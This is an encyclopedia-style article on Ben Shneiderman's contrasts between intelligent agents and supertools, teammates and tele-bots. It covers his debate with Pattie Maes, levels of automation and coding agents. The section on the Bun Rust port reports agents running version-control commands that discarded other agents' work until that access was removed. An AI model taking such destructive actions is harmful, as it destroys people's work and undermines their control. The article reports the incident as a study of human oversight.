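# Shneiderman's four contrasts between autonomous agents and human-controlled tools

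## Two goals of AI research and the four pairs drawn from them

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist, an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland and one of the founders of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. In a June 2020 paper, and at greater length in his book *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, 2022), he argued that the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) products choose between two families of metaphors. One family models the product on an independent actor, such as a colleague or companion, and the other on equipment that a person operates. Shneiderman arranged the metaphors in four pairs, one from each family, and recommended the equipment metaphors for products meant for wide use.

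A design metaphor is a familiar thing that designers use as the model for a new system. The computer desktop, for example, has folders and a trash can, so anyone who has thrown away paper can guess what happens to a file dropped there. The metaphor suggests features and names, and it gives the user a role, here that of an office worker tidying papers. A designer who thinks of a calendar program as a secretary will be inclined to give it a voice and let it accept invitations, while one who thinks of it as an instrument will show the free hours and leave accepting to the user. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from the book published by Engadget, Shneiderman complained that many designers never consider any model except the way people deal with one another.

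Shneiderman came to this view as a computer scientist. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled writing enthusiastically about AI as an undergraduate in mathematics and physics. Later, while teaching data processing at a community college, he saw how hard students could find things that seemed obvious to him. At Indiana University he learned experimental methods from the psychologist Richard Mayer and began to study how people performed with different programming languages and tools. A reviewer in The New Atlantis credits him with pioneering work, from the 1980s on, on highlighted hyperlinks and touchscreen keyboards. He calls his general approach human-centered AI, and other researchers have taken it up. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) presents it as a philosophy and a method for building systems that augment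 people rather than replace them.

### The emulation goal and the application goal

In *Design Lessons from AI's Two Grand Goals* (IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society, June 2020), Shneiderman sorted AI research by what the researchers hope to achieve. Those who pursue the emulation goal want to understand human abilities and build machines that match or exceed them. Those who pursue the application goal want to use AI methods to make widely used products and services. Both may work with the same algorithm but judge it differently. A researcher who wants to equal human vision would judge face-recognition software by comparing it with a person, while a camera maker who wants portraits in focus would judge it by whether customers get the pictures they want.

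Shneiderman regards both goals as valuable. He sees problems when assumptions from one goal drive work on the other, and he worries most about the assumption that a machine should resemble a person. A researcher trying to reproduce human walking or conversation is aiming for resemblance, but in a product it is only one option, and the designer may never have considered another. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, an online overview of his project, wrote that the emulation goal had often encouraged a belief in human-like machines where users might be better off with designs they can understand and direct. His general claim applies in both directions, and commercial habits could presumably damage science too, as when a laboratory drops a hard question about human vision because its current model sells. However, all four of his pairs concern assumptions carried from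 emulation into application.

Shneiderman acknowledged that the two goals simplify a varied field and that most people's beliefs lie somewhere between them. An engineer may want both to learn how the human hand grips and to sell a gripper. The goals are therefore better understood as motives, which can mix within one project or person, than as opposing camps.

In the book Shneiderman renamed them the "science goal" and the "innovation goal", and he changed their definitions slightly in its twelfth chapter, *Science and Innovation Goals* (2022). Researchers with the science goal study computational agents and how people perceive, think and move, to build machines that equal or outdo people at particular tasks. The old name, "emulation", described an activity and left open whether it was wise for a given purpose, whereas few researchers would refuse the title "science". The innovation goal,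 which Shneiderman notes that some would call the engineering goal, is to develop widely used products and services by applying human-centered AI methods. The application goal of 2020 had required only AI methods. The new definition of what product makers are trying to do thus includes Shneiderman's own recommendation, and a company that sells millions of companion robots would fit the 2020 definition better than the later one.

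### The names of the pairs

Each pair sets an image that comes readily to people who pursue emulation beside one that Shneiderman thinks better suited to application.

| What the designer is making | 2020 paper | 2022 book |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps with a task | Intelligent agent or powerful tool | Intelligent agents and supertools |
| A machine that works with people | Simulated teammate or teleoperated device | Teammates and tele-bots |
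| A highly automated system | Autonomous system or supervisory control | Assured autonomy and control centers |
| A robot or device for everyday use | Humanoid robot or mechanoid appliance | Social robots and active appliances |

An intelligent agent is software that pursues goals on a user's behalf and chooses its own steps, whereas a supertool is a highly automated tool that extends the abilities of the person steering it. A teammate is a machine meant to work with people as a human colleague would. A tele-bot is a partly automated machine controlled by a human operator, often from a distance. Assured autonomy is operation without human intervention, backed by evidence that the system will behave safely. A control center is a place or interface from which people watch, direct and override automated systems. Social robots engage people through human-like or animal-like form, speech or emotion.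 Active appliances, such as dishwashers and thermostats, sense and act within a well-understood task after the user sets the desired result.

Shneiderman introduced the later names gradually. In his September 2020 commentary *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas*, Shneiderman (2020) still wrote of "powerful tool-like appliances" and tele-operated devices, and he asked the field to change its language, imagery and metaphors. His 2021 magazine essay uses the terms supertools and active appliances. *Human-Centered AI* (2021), a conference paper, contrasts assured autonomy with "supervised autonomy", a phrase he later dropped. By October 2021 he had settled on the final terms, and in his lecture slides he called the Bloomberg Terminal, a workstation for financial data, a supertool and the Mars rovers tele-bots. The pairs became the titles of chapters 13 to 16 in the table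 of contents that Shneiderman (2021) posted for the book *Human-Centered AI*, and he kept all four in the 2025 edition.

Some of the renaming was a search for catchier words, but it also changed the contrasts. "Supervisory control" was an established engineering term. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people oversee machines, used it for an arrangement in which people set goals and monitor while a computer carries out the steps. That relation between operator and machine can exist in a cockpit, a car or a kitchen. "Control center" is easier to picture because it brings to mind a room with screens, but a designer could more easily take it to apply only to large, staffed installations.

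Shneiderman's terms for the autonomous side became more respectable. He dropped "simulated", which implied pretense, from "simulated teammate". "Assured autonomy" includes the safety evidence that a careful engineer would demand, so the human-controlled alternative now has to be better than autonomy at its best. The robot pair changed from words about shape, "humanoid" (human-like) and "mechanoid" (machine-like), to words about conduct, "social" and "active". The newer pair can therefore include a furry robot animal or a talking device with almost no body.

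The boundaries between the four pairs are loose. A reviewer in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) found considerable overlap among them, and Shneiderman hoped that users would come to value tele-bots "as supertools", a term from another pair. The pairs are best read as four questions about one product: who chooses the steps, how the work is shared, who intervenes when something goes wrong, and how the product behaves toward people.

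### Ten levels on one line, and two axes

All four human-controlled terms assume that a machine can do a great deal by itself while a person remains in charge. An influential way of thinking about automation largely excludes this combination. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 2 it presents all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

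As automation moves up the scale, the person no longer sees some options, then loses the power to withhold approval, and finally loses any assurance of being told what happened. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the February 2020 draft of a journal article, called this one-dimensional thinking, because a designer who accepts the scale can add automation only by reducing human control. He admitted that one of his own textbooks had repeated the idea. He found the same trade-off in the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, and in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) he called it a misguided belief in a "zero-sum game".

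Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In the same year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and executing it. A designer can automate one stage heavily and another lightly. Shneiderman accepted this as a refinement but thought it still implied that full automation was the goal, though that reading is open to objection.

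His replacement is a chart with computer automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, both running from low to high. A designer rates a product on each axis separately. An airbag belongs at the lower right, with high automation and low human control. It must inflate before the driver could react, so its safety depends on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. A piano belongs at the upper left. The player does nearly everything and wants to, because the satisfaction lies in mastering the instrument. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are at the lower left, where both ratings are low.

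The elevator goes at the upper right, the region of high human control and high automation. Passengers choose a direction and a floor, watch the display and hear a tone on arrival. Algorithms send several cars where the demand is, the doors open only at a floor, triply redundant safety systems keep the car from falling, and firefighters can override the normal program. This placement is less certain than the others because a passenger controls little besides the destination, and Shneiderman also used elevator shafts as his example of a setting so standardized that computers can take greater control. The elevator's level of human control depends on whether one counts a passenger's decisions or considers how much they matter to the passenger. Shneiderman offered no way of measuring either axis and listed objective measures of control and autonomy as future work, so placing a system on the chart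 is a matter of judgment.

Shneiderman usually aims for the upper right, where human control and automation are both high, but he makes exceptions for devices such as airbags and pianos. He also marked danger zones at the extremes of both axes. One example of too much automation is the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manufacturer left out of the pilots' manual. Too much human control lets people make fatal mistakes that a simple guard would stop. He approves of self-cleaning ovens whose doors stay locked above 600 degrees Fahrenheit, even though the lock takes a choice away from the cook. He places the car of 1980 at high human control and modest automation, and the self-driving car of 2020 at high automation and too little human control. He would like to see a car with plenty of both by 2040.

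Shneiderman places a product at the upper right if it is comprehensible, predictable and controllable. A system is comprehensible if its users can tell what state it is in and what choices they have. It is predictable if they can foresee what it will do next and what their own actions will cause. It is controllable if they can start it, steer it, stop it and, where possible, reverse what it has done. His Prometheus Principles turn these criteria into interface rules. They call for consistent interfaces in which users can form and revise their intentions, a continuous display of the objects that matter, and rapid actions in small, reversible steps. Users should also get feedback on each action, indicators of progress and a report on completion. In an elevator, the lit button is feedback, the floor display shows progress and the tone reports arrival, whereas an airbag gives the driver none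 of these when it deploys.

Alongside the 2020 pairs, Shneiderman proposed a "compromise design", in which AI methods run inside a product whose user stays in control. In the book he wrote of "combined designs" instead. "Compromise" suggests that each side gives something up, a trade-off he rejects with the two-axis chart. In the chapter on teammates, he described combined designs as taking limited but mature features from the teammate model and embedding them in devices that people control directly or remotely. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, used the phrase more broadly, for any union of AI algorithms with human-centered thinking. The narrower sense is more useful to a designer because it specifies which features to borrow and where to put them.

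Shneiderman's favorite illustration is the camera in a cell phone. The software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for poor light and shaking hands. The screen previews the picture, and the user frames it, zooms and decides when to take it. The automation makes mistakes, such as focusing on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it. A user who knows the camera can move the focus by touching the person on the screen.

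## Intelligent agents and supertools

The first pair concerns software that helps a person with a task. AI researchers use "intelligent agent" very broadly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on people who work with such systems, defines an intelligent agent as an autonomous entity that observes its environment through sensors, changes it through actuators such as motors, and pursues goals. It also notes that the literature uses "agent" and "automation" interchangeably. A thermostat nearly meets the review's definition, but Shneiderman would class it as an active appliance. His pair requires the narrower meaning of software that acts on a user's behalf.

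According to The Next Web's summary of the book, supertools combine AI with human-centered thinking to make products more valuable and more acceptable. That describes the aim, but Shneiderman's examples better show what the user does. In the slides for a June 2021 talk, Shneiderman (2021) listed digital camera controls, route choices in navigation software, autocompletion in text messages and spelling correction. In each, the software works quickly and unseen, and the user can accept or reject what it offers.

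The terms "intelligent agent" and "supertool" suggest opposite answers about who takes the initiative, who chooses the steps, and whether people describe the system as thinking, but real products mix the answers. A spelling corrector takes the initiative by marking words nobody asked it to check, yet Shneiderman counts it as a supertool. Navigation software chooses every turn of a route but does nothing until the driver enters a destination. A chatbot with a name and a personality may seem to think, even if it only replies when someone types. The criticisms of agents also have different sources. Unwanted interruptions come from software that takes the initiative, loss of control comes from software that chooses the steps, and confusion about who is to blame for a mistake can come merely from describing the software as thinking.

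### The debate with Pattie Maes

The contrast between agents and tools predates Shneiderman's four pairs. In the 1990s, Dix, Finlay and Hassell, in *Environments for cooperating agents*, distinguished a passive interface that provides tools from an active one that cooperates with the user as a colleague, and judged each useful in different contexts. The best-known argument over the contrast took place in 1997, when Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, director of the MIT Media Laboratory's Software Agents Group, at two conferences. A magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

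Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for a style of interface that was already used successfully. The user points at visible objects, acts on them in small reversible steps, such as dragging a file to the trash, and sees each result within a tenth of a second. His main example was FilmFinder, which plotted films as dots by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to exclude long films or chose a category such as drama, and the dots changed at once. When fewer than 25 remained, the titles appeared.

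He then showed the records of 4,700 young offenders in Maryland, plotted by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases had taken far longer. Some of the dots formed lines, which his team first thought were a fault in the program. When they clicked on the dots, they found that the police had brought in a group of young people from one county on a single day for narcotics possession. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate the patterns a person sees in a tenth of a second. The example shows the value of an overview, but it is weaker as an argument against agents, because software can search for unusual clusters without a programmer foreseeing any particular one.

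Maes defined a software agent by four properties. It is personalized, meaning it knows one user's habits and interests. It is proactive, meaning it can take the initiative. It keeps running while the user does other things, and it adapts as the user's interests change. She avoided the phrases "intelligent agents" and "autonomous agents", which she thought were even more problematic than "agent" alone.

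She argued that people needed such software because they were overloaded. Twenty years earlier, each computer had one user, who had put every file in its place. By 1997 users had access to the World Wide Web, which had no overall structure and changed all the time. The typical user was becoming a consumer who could not program a video recorder. People also had more and more to keep track of, and overloaded people delegate, as professors do to students.

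Letizia and Kasbah, two systems from her laboratory, illustrate what she meant. Letizia extracted keywords from the web pages a person visited and searched ahead through the links on the current page for others of interest. Kasbah was a marketplace for secondhand books and music. A seller could ask $12 for a CD, set a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and tell the agent to bargain hard until near the deadline. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents while the seller did something else.

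Maes also argued that people would still want to delegate if they had better interfaces. She said she would not fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. She accepted that she would never learn about engines, because she wanted to learn about other things. Shneiderman's demonstrations do not answer this point, because they show how well a person can do a task, not whether the person wants to do it. An audience member told him that his visualizations were beside the point, since supporters of agents would gladly accept the best visualization available.

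Shneiderman directly criticized presenting software as a person. He argued that it misleads designers, deceives users, makes the software's behavior harder to predict and obscures the responsibility of programmers or operators for computer failures. He also thought that people want to feel they did the job themselves. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a later review of research on the sense of agency (the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects), gives this last claim some support. It concludes that highly automated systems can weaken the sense of agency, with a loss of motivation and effort. However, this evidence concerns automation in general and would count equally against a supertool that left its user too little to do.

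Both sides made concessions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive software. He separated the interface, which users want to be predictable, from a level "below the table" where algorithms may adapt freely. A car, for example, responds predictably to the key and pedal while hidden controls adjust the engine to temperature and fuel mixture. Near the end he allowed that agents might mature into software that runs underneath a direct-manipulation interface. Maes said agents complement such interfaces and cannot replace them. She agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, and that users must be able to bypass an agent and never feel out of control. She proposed a FilmFinder in which an agent would highlight the parts of the display likely to interest the viewer.

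Maes had taken a harder line in a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions about the internet, where she said that agents were the only solution to online complexity and that better interfaces would not be enough. Her position and Shneiderman's were never fully opposed, though. That same year they both took part in a panel listed as Riecken, Maes and colleagues (1995), *Dealing with complexity*, whose subtitle referred to uniting agents and direct manipulation. In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman described Maes as advancing a vision of machine autonomy. Her agents did act unprompted, but his description leaves out her insistence on user control.

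After the concessions, Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about initiative. Maes thought that people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and let an agent suggest a film, while Shneiderman wanted automation that increases users' abilities and preserves their responsibility. Maes agreed that people should be responsible for their agents but saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software. According to Elon University, she had predicted in the same 1995 interview that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want.

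### What each term commits a designer to

A designer building an agent needs a model of the user, because the software has to act on preferences the user has not stated at that moment. Maes described several ways to get one in an interview with Edge. The user can program the agent directly, the agent can detect patterns in the user's behavior and offer to automate them, or it can draw on the solutions of other people who have faced the same problem. Maes said the information in the model should belong to the user alone, who would decide who sees it. She also recommended making the model available to the user. Shneiderman praised that idea and said he rarely saw it in work on agents.

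Permissions are the next requirement. Kasbah's minimum price is a simple example, because it limits the harm a bad negotiation can do and the seller understands it without knowing how the agent bargains. The agent must also report back, since its user was elsewhere while it worked. Maes grouped these requirements under understanding and control, and called them a challenge for interface designers. A further condition, that errors do little harm, came up when a listener asked about hospitals and cockpits. Maes had concentrated on tasks that meet it, such as recommending web pages, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that are always right.

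A supertool does without most of the user model. Its designer has to let users see what they need and act on it themselves, and Shneiderman explained how in his six Prometheus Principles of 2020. The principles keep much of direct manipulation, including visible objects, rapid reversible actions and feedback. They also call for progress indicators and completion reports, which were not in the short definition he gave in the 1997 debate. Users need these mainly when a machine keeps working after they start it, as a dishwasher does. By 2020, his rules for tools therefore included a form of the reporting back that Maes required of agents.

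An agent's mistakes are likely to come from a wrong guess about what the user wants. A supertool avoids guessing by requiring the user's attention, which Maes thought people were running out of. A navigation program can reduce both wrong guesses and the attention needed by offering three routes, which the user can compare on a map in a few seconds. The same approach would not work for a choice among thousands of unfamiliar items unless software first selected a few.

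### The phone camera and Heer's three systems

The phone camera shows how much automation a supertool can contain. The table follows Shneiderman's description through the taking of one picture.

| Step | What the camera does | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a type of picture | Offers the available modes and filters | Portrait, panorama, video, slow motion or time lapse, and any filter |
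| Composing | Updates the preview as the phone moves | Where to point the camera and how far to zoom |
| Setting focus and exposure | Sets aperture and focus, and compensates for difficult light and shaking hands | Nothing, or a new focus point chosen by touch |
| Using the flash | Decides whether to fire, if left on automatic | On, off or automatic |
| Taking the picture | Records the image | The moment |
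| Editing | Applies the adjustments | Brightness, contrast, cropping and removal of red eyes |

In an automatic camera, the software chooses the steps for focus and exposure. In the 1997 debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and most of his pictures came out blurred. He did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put part of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, part perhaps on Wexelblat as its user, and part perhaps on the manufacturer for not providing proper feedback.

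A phone automates more than that camera did, but its preview can show that the focus is on the wrong object before the user takes the picture. The user can then correct it with a touch. This suggests that feedback and a way to correct the focus made the mistake easier to avoid, and that the designer did not need to reduce the automation. Maes's description and Shneiderman's both fit the phone, because an agent-like process selects the focus and the person holding the phone operates a tool.

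Photography is an easy case because anyone can judge a photograph by looking at it, a bad one does no harm, and the whole process takes seconds. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist whom Shneiderman credits with finding new ways to use automation to support human control, extends the approach to slower and more skilled tasks. In data cleaning, an analyst selects part of a messy table, and the software proposes ways to transform it. In exploratory data visualization, the software suggests charts related to the one on screen. In translation, it offers wording as the translator types, which the translator can accept or ignore.

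In all three cases the software takes the initiative, as Maes wanted, and its proposals appear in the table, chart or text that the person is working on. The person can judge each proposal before it takes effect, which works because each one is small. An analyst can check one change to a column of dates, and a translator can read a phrase at a glance, but neither could check a thousand proposals an hour as carefully.

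### Coding agents

By the time of the book's 2025 edition, programmers were starting to delegate on a large scale to coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read and edit files, run commands and run tests toward a goal that a person states in ordinary language. In 1997 Shneiderman had judged natural-language interaction unsuccessful, citing several database and spreadsheet products that had disappeared. Maes had attributed their disagreement partly to the users they studied, since his were professionals with well-organized data and hers were untrained people on the web. Coding agents do not fit that explanation, because their users are often professionals. Students made a similar objection, using the programming assistant GitHub Copilot as their example, in the slides for Krishna's *Discussion #1*, from a 2023 university course.

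*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes delegation on this scale in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its code was mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He did it in 11 days by supervising copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in about 50 automated workflows. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner disclosed that he works there and used an unreleased model, so he had an interest in the project's success.

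He began by talking with Claude for about three hours about how patterns in the old code should map to the new language, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and other agents checked their proposals. Sumner read both documents himself. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the procedure on three of them.

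The full run went wrong within about two minutes. Several agents were sharing one copy of the code, and some ran version-control commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, which interfered with the others' work. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands and divided the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents each. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two reviewing agents checked every line. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the code compiled at that point, and agents spent roughly 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

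Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, searched the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. This independently confirms that Anthropic shipped the code to users, but does not measure how many new faults the code contains.

The Bun port is a mixed case on the three questions. Sumner took the initiative and set the goal, while the agents chose most of the detailed steps. He also described them in human terms, writing that the Claude that wrote the code "wants" it to be accepted. Shneiderman had warned that such language leads designers to leave out important things, but here Sumner added a safeguard. He gave the reviewing agents only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. An engineer could justify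 the same separation without mentioning wants, because a reviewer who sees the author's reasoning may repeat the author's mistakes, but the comparison with human colleagues was still useful.

Several of the Prometheus Principles survived in a changed form. Users should be able to express and revise their intentions, and the porting guide, the three-file trial and the edits to the workflows all allowed this. The guide also served as Maes's user model, with the advantage that Sumner could read and correct it. Feedback was plentiful, but much of it, such as compiler errors, went to the agents. Sumner followed a summary of it through the workflows' output and the share of tests that passed.

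The continuous display of the objects of interest was preserved least. Nobody can read 1,300 lines a minute, so for most of the 11 days Sumner read the workflows' output and, when he found a problem, changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. Operators of control centers also face the question of how many such systems one person can watch. The early mishap also exposed a weakness in reversibility. In a word processor, only the user can press undo, but Sumner's agents could run the commands that discard work. These commands are normally used to recover from mistakes, and the agents caused damage with them until he removed their access.

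Tests replaced much of the human inspection. Bun's existing test suite made about a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so it did not depend on the language of the code it tested. The suite let Sumner meet Maes's condition that errors should do little harm, because a mistake caught before release wastes only some computing time. Few projects start with such a complete definition of success. An agent asked to design a new feature has no old version to match, and its user has to decide whether the result is right.

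In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary programming at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90% of its requests as AI-authored. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI tools with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

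The company approached its target after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they adopted the tools and kept rising with use, but took roughly nine months to double. The number of requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more requests than human review, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, as did later fixes.

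Reviewers may have approved changes silently because the code was good, which the flat reversal rate supports, or because they looked less closely. Reversals record only the faults that someone noticed and thought serious enough to undo, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also covers a single company with unlimited access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them, so He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

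Research on public software projects also finds that human attention is uneven. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated requests receive no review and that people often steer the agent without independently checking its code. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The two findings are compatible if reviewers skip many requests and work harder on the rest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than human requests, although requests from four of the agents drew more comments. Comment counts are an imperfect measure of human attention, since bots wrote about half of the comments at the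 company He and colleagues studied.

Approval is the supertool feature that coding agents most clearly keep, but these studies suggest that people can keep approving changes while inspecting them less. Many public projects now have rules meant to protect approval. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), they generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result, which is close to the responsibility Shneiderman asked for in 1997. The paper adds that existing studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes. Reviewing is getting harder, because the requests that AI added at He and colleagues' company were larger than before and more often contained new features and bug fixes, which take more effort to check than routine changes.

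## Teammates and tele-bots

The second pair moves from software to machines that share work with people, mostly robots. It contrasts the teammate, which acts like a colleague, with the tele-bot, which an operator controls. A bomb-disposal robot could be designed as either. If its makers designed it as a teammate, the squad would tell it about a suspicious bag, and it would propose an approach and keep the squad informed. If they designed it as a tele-bot, a technician would see the bag through the robot's camera, drive the robot up to it and work the gripper.

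"Teammate" describes a working relationship in which the members share a goal and depend on one another, while "tele-bot" describes a way of operating a device, so one machine can fit both descriptions or neither. A drone flown by a pilot is a tele-bot, and if it also warns the ground crew that it will arrive late, it does something a good colleague would do. An airbag is neither, because it has no operator and no way to coordinate with the driver. Shneiderman came close to acknowledging the overlap when he wondered whether users could keep the control that a tele-bot gives them and still benefit from the helpfulness that "teammate" suggests. His combined designs, which borrow features from the teammate model, imply that they can.

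Tele-bots existed before the name. The HFES reviewer described them as automation that can move and handle things in remote regions, and was reminded of Sheridan's work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank derived their ten levels of automation from a study of remotely operated underwater robots. The title of their table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". The scale that Shneiderman blames for one-dimensional thinking therefore began as a list of options for one decision in operating a tele-bot, and later researchers extended it to whole systems.

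### What "teammate" commits a designer to

Shneiderman took his account of what a machine teammate would need from Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They wrote that people who work together enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Drivers on a highway have one, although each is only trying to get home safely. A driver rushing someone to the hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to signal that the usual expectations no longer hold. The partners must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. During an Army exercise that the researchers observed, a brigade commander telephoned a staff member because the shared display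 could not show whether that person had noticed a critical event.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. The last column of the table extends the list to tele-bots, which Klein and colleagues did not discuss.

| Challenge | What a machine teammate has to do | Does a tele-bot need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot continue | Only the signal |
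| Adequate models | Track what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty | No |
| Predictability | Behave as others expect, and foresee what they will do | The first half |
| Directability | Let people set and change the limits on its behavior | Yes |
| Status and intentions | Show its state, targets and next actions | Yes |
| Interpreting signals | Read cues such as a partner's pauses or hurry | No, since the operator gives commands |
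| Goal negotiation | Convey its goals and revise them when the situation changes | No, since the operator sets the goals |
| Collaboration | Treat every plan as provisional and open to discussion | Partly, since the operator can change the plan |
| Attention management | Point people to what matters without swamping them | Yes, once much is automated |
| Cost control | Keep the effort of coordinating low | Yes |

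Some of the challenges conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt to the machine. Klein and colleagues suggested policies as one way to keep a machine directable. Policies are explicit limits that people can tighten or loosen while the system runs, without rewriting its code. A designer could let a robot move freely in an empty warehouse and restrict it when people come in.

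Showing status is difficult. Pilots using the most automated airliner flight systems often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice builds up on one wing, the automation can compensate so smoothly that the crew notices nothing until the system nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots may then take over too late or unprepared. Alarms at fixed thresholds help little because they tend to go off too early and too often, or too late. Klein and colleagues concluded that people need a model of the machine as a participant, and they rejected the common advice to build automation that people barely notice. Maes had counted near-invisibility among the strengths of the most successful agents, so advocates of machine partners have disagreed about how visible the machine should be.

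In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with one another. They expected that some machines might eventually be team members the way a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and with little sense of nuance. Language models have since made some of the challenges on their list look closer to being met. Sumner's opening conversation with Claude about the Bun port resembles the provisional planning described in the eighth challenge, although he set the goal himself and did not have to negotiate it.

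### What "tele-bot" commits a designer to

A tele-bot requires a human operator whom others can identify. Shneiderman reports that the US Air Force renamed its drones from unmanned vehicles to "remotely piloted vehicles" to make responsibility clear. Many of the pilots work from a base in Nevada and fly missions in distant countries. In Canada, an operator must meet a long list of knowledge requirements to get a license for such an aircraft. The new name did not change the aircraft, but a license has practical consequences because an examiner can only test a particular person on particular skills. Designers can then use those skills to judge what the operator can be expected to handle.

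The operator also needs continuous feedback and a way to stop what the machine is doing. Shneiderman's 2021 slides illustrate this with the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The version he quoted requires systems that trained operators can readily understand, traceable feedback on system status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so its rules on feedback apply even when an operator isn't steering the weapon at every moment.

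Finally, the designer automates bounded functions, which have a known beginning, end and purpose. Drones can hover, circle at a fixed altitude, return to their take-off point or follow waypoints that the operator has chosen. Shneiderman still counts them as tele-bots. The operator can judge each function separately, for example by checking whether a hovering drone stays in place or drifts. The boundary is harder to draw for a function such as "search this valley", because the drone would have to decide where to look and what counts as a find.

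A tele-bot therefore leaves the operator to interpret the scene, which can be a lot of work. The teammate model is meant to relieve the operator of this work, but Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012) warned in the guest editorial *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* that the help may only change the form of the work. They compared automated assistance to a five-year-old helping with the dishes, which means less washing for the adult but adds the job of watching the child.

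### Groom and Nass, and the reply of teaming researchers

Experiments by the psychologist Clifford Nass and his team at Stanford University encouraged the idea of robot teammates by showing that people respond socially to computers. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested whether 56 people would readily form team relationships with a computer. But by 2007 Nass and his student Victoria Groom had rejected the idea. Shneiderman was pleased to find their statement that "Simply put, robots fail as teammates."

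Groom and Nass argue that robots lack what teammates need. According to a review by McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, they expected team members to have a common goal and shared mental models (similar pictures of the task and of one another), put the group's needs above their own, see their dependence on one another as a good thing, know and fulfill their roles, and trust each other. Robots fall short mainly because they have no robust mental models and little self-awareness. Groom and Nass also argue that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it as one, and that people will react badly when it fails to behave like one.

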